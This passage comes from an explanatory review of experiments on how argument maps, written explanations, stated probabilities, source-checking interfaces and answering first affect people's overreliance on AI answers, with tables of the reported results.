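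The table shows how results with the map differed from results with text. Changes are in percentage points.

| | Logic problems in words | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers followed | −14 | +11 (not reliable) |
| Wrong AI answers replaced with the right one | +13 | −23 |
| Right AI answers rejected | +3 (not reliable) | +19 |
| Time per question | No reliable difference | 8.5 seconds less |
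| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

(The two figures marked "not reliable" follow from the paper's published coefficients.)

On the logic problems, the map reduced overreliance (p = .033). The benefit came from the hard questions, where people followed wrong answers 20 points less often. The map made no measurable difference on easy questions, perhaps because people could solve those without much help from the text.

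The small rise in rejected right answers may be due to chance, but it would matter with a more accurate AI. In this experiment the AI was right two thirds of the time, and the map raised the share of good decisions (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) by about 3 points. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 85% of the time, the extra right answers they rejected would outnumber the extra wrong answers they caught.

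Wang and colleagues also used four survey questions to measure "need for cognition", a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and split participants at the median score. On the logic problems, the higher-scoring half followed wrong answers 20 points less often with the map than with text (p = .024), while the other half showed no reliable difference.

In an analysis covering both kinds of task, seeing a map reduced overreliance more among keen thinkers (those with higher scores), but they also rejected more right answers. The map didn't raise their share of good decisions reliably more than other people's. It may largely have made them more sceptical in general.

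On the picture puzzles, the map was worse than text for both high and low scorers. It described shapes and positions in abstract terms, so readers had to work out what each box referred to in the picture before they could check it. Many participants asked for highlighting on the picture.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the map gave people a false sense of understanding and made flawed reasoning more credible. People spent less time on each puzzle, which fits this explanation, but their decisions fit it less well. If the map had only made the AI more convincing, people would also have accepted more right answers, but they rejected 19 percentage points more of them. Many may not have been able to tell what the map was describing.

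The experiment compares two ways of presenting a rationale. Every answer included one, so the results don't show whether either format is better than giving no rationale.

### An explanation or a stated probability

An AI system can also leave out the argument and state only how likely its answer is to be right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with explanations on similar tasks. One experiment gave picture puzzles to 100 science and engineering students, and another gave LSAT questions to 80. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

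The display showed a probability for every answer option, so a reader who doubted the AI's choice could see which option was second most likely. The table leaves out some groups in the picture-puzzle experiment. For that experiment, the accuracy with explanations can be calculated from the other two percentages.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Correct decisions | Clarity (1–5) |
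|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.50 |
| Picture puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.42 |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| LSAT | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.70 |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.74 |

On the picture puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many wrong AI answers as people who saw explanations. But the differences between the groups weren't significant (p = .055), and overall accuracy was similar. The answers also came from different systems. Those with explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and those with probabilities came from DCNet, a program trained on this type of puzzle. Some of DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to correct.

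On the LSAT questions, the AI's explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 25.5 points compared with probabilities (p < .001). About 20 of those points came from people accepting more right answers. The explanations may also have helped people correct wrong ones, but a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −3 to 28 points. The paper reports the same test statistics for corrections and for overall accuracy, so one set is probably a copying error.

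The probabilities were a weak alternative to explanations on the LSAT questions, because GPT-5 often gave its wrong answers a very high probability. A reader who trusted those figures would have accepted the wrong answers. An explanation can help in such cases if its argument contains a flaw the reader can see.

In Cohen's study, the people who read AI explanations were the only group to do better than the AI's own 60%. However, Fernandes and colleagues tested 559 people on similar problems and found no improvement from showing reasoning. Their participants came from the general public and could question the chatbot, whereas Cohen's were students who had only the displayed text. Cohen's study had 20 people per group, so its result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

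Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit problems in words, which fits the trouble people had using argument maps for pictures. But their two tasks also differed in AI models, explanation quality and how informative the probabilities were, so they can't attribute the difference in results to the task alone.

### Do people prefer the format that helps them?

The explanations people rate highest are sometimes also the ones they make the best decisions with. On the LSAT questions, participants rated the AI's explanations highest for clarity and understanding, and they also made the best decisions with them.

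Wang and colleagues found the opposite. On logic problems, people who used the map judged wrong answers better than people who read text, but they were less satisfied and found the task more demanding. On picture puzzles, people who used the map judged worse but found it more satisfying, engaging and helpful. These ratings come from separate groups, so nobody compared the two formats and chose between them.

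Students in the experiment by Lim and colleagues narrowly chose planning first as the most helpful format, with 13 votes to 11 for plain steps. But participants who used it found only half of the faulty steps. The students judged sub-questions more accurately. They gave that format the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong, and it ranked second for helping participants find faulty steps.

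A format can also make people feel surer without helping them. In a preliminary study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved picture puzzles in three stages. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their own answer after seeing each one.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
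| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made these students more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. A developer therefore couldn't tell whether the explanation had improved their answers by asking whether it had made them surer.

### Lower trust without more editing

A display can make people more cautious without changing what they do. For *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into single claims and matches them to claims in the source papers. It shows readers which claims have support and lists in red relevant points that the chatbot left out.

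The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. One draft summarised all four papers, and the other defended one paper against likely criticism.

| | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
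| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary links (p = .015), but they kept about as much of its wording (p = .313). With the ordinary links, people who trusted the AI more also changed less of its text (a correlation of .57), while with PaperTrail the correlation was close to zero (.06).

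Time pressure may explain much of this. The researchers told participants to aim for 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." People also found PaperTrail harder to use, and some complained that it was cluttered.

Keeping a draft's wording isn't necessarily overreliance. The similarity score measures how many words changed, regardless of their importance, so correcting one false number would hardly affect it. Someone who checked every claim and found the draft accurate would score close to 1, and so would someone who checked nothing. The experiment shows that people can lose trust without rewriting more, but not that they left mistakes in the text. Kim and colleagues did count mistakes in their fact-checking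 experiment, and they found that links to sources helped people reject wrong answers.

### Answering before the AI does

Fernandes and colleagues recommend that people think about a problem before they see the AI's reasoning. They can then compare their own answer with the AI's. Otherwise, they may adopt the AI's answer and look for reasons to agree with it. The research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* gives this advice some support, although such measures don't always work.

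When an AI disagrees with people's first answer, they seem to keep their own mainly if they feel sure of it. In the three-stage study by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was 1 out of 5, and 36% of the time when it was 5. This helps if their confidence is justified, but only 37% of the students' first answers were right, so keeping one often meant keeping a mistake.

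Answering first also doesn't stop people from being influenced by what they read next. Participants in the hiring experiment from *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* decided on each candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation, but visible reasoning still made them agree with it more often. Participants in the argument-map experiment also answered first, and the format still changed how often they followed wrong answers.

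Answering first may still have helped, because the reasoning might have swayed people more if they hadn't. Neither experiment could test this, since everyone in both gave a first answer. To measure any benefit, researchers would have to vary the first answer and the reasoning separately, so that some people answer first and see the reasoning, some do only one of these, and some do neither.

People can also do badly at combining their own answer with an AI's. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants made numerical estimates with advice from a language model, and half of the advice was poor. Their final estimates were off by 47.0% on average, no real improvement on their unaided estimates. Always choosing the better estimate, their own or the model's, would have reduced the error to 29.0%. Nobody could choose perfectly every time, but the gap leaves a lot of room for improvement.

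Asking people for their own answer first also has drawbacks. It takes time, even when the AI is right and the person has nothing to add. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier research in which forcing people to engage with an AI's output made them less satisfied, and they warn that people work around a system that puts too many obstacles in their way. A designer could ask for a first answer only when the stakes are high or the user is likely to know something relevant.

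### Saying what the AI does not know

A first answer records what someone concluded, but not why. Suppose a manager in the hiring game sees a candidate with weak education, average experience and an excellent personality fit, and decides to hire. The AI, which doesn't have the fit score, recommends against hiring and gives three reasons based on education and experience. The manager's decision now conflicts with the AI's recommendation, and only the recommendation comes with written reasons.

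If the manager had written "fit is 5, and the AI hasn't seen it", the record would include an important fact that the AI's reasons don't account for, even if they are all sound. The manager could then treat the AI's advice as a reasonable judgment of the other two scores and ask whether the fit score is enough to change it.

Asking people to name what the AI lacks might also keep them from counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did, because they must first work out what it already has. Asking them for a first answer doesn't make them do this.

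Chen, Gao and Liang told participants once that the AI lacked the fit score, but didn't ask them to state each candidate's score and how it should affect the decision. A single announcement may lose its effect over 20 candidates, especially if each comes with a new argument about education and experience.

The demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues come closer to a test. People made smaller errors when they could see what information the algorithm used, but the algorithm gave predictions without supporting arguments. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a request to state what the AI doesn't know alongside visible reasoning.

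The method has weak points. A chatbot user often can't tell what information the system has, particularly if it can search the web or use earlier conversations. Some people may discount an impression they can't put into words. Others will write down something false, like the participant who misremembered the prison tour, and may then defend it more stubbornly because they wrote it down.

Researchers could test the idea in the hiring game by showing two groups the same AI reasoning. Both groups would make a first decision, but only the second would also state what the AI was missing. If the statement works as intended, the second group should overrule the AI more often when the fit score points strongly against its recommendation, and no more often when the score supports it. If the second group overruled the AI more often in both cases, the statement would only have made them more sceptical.
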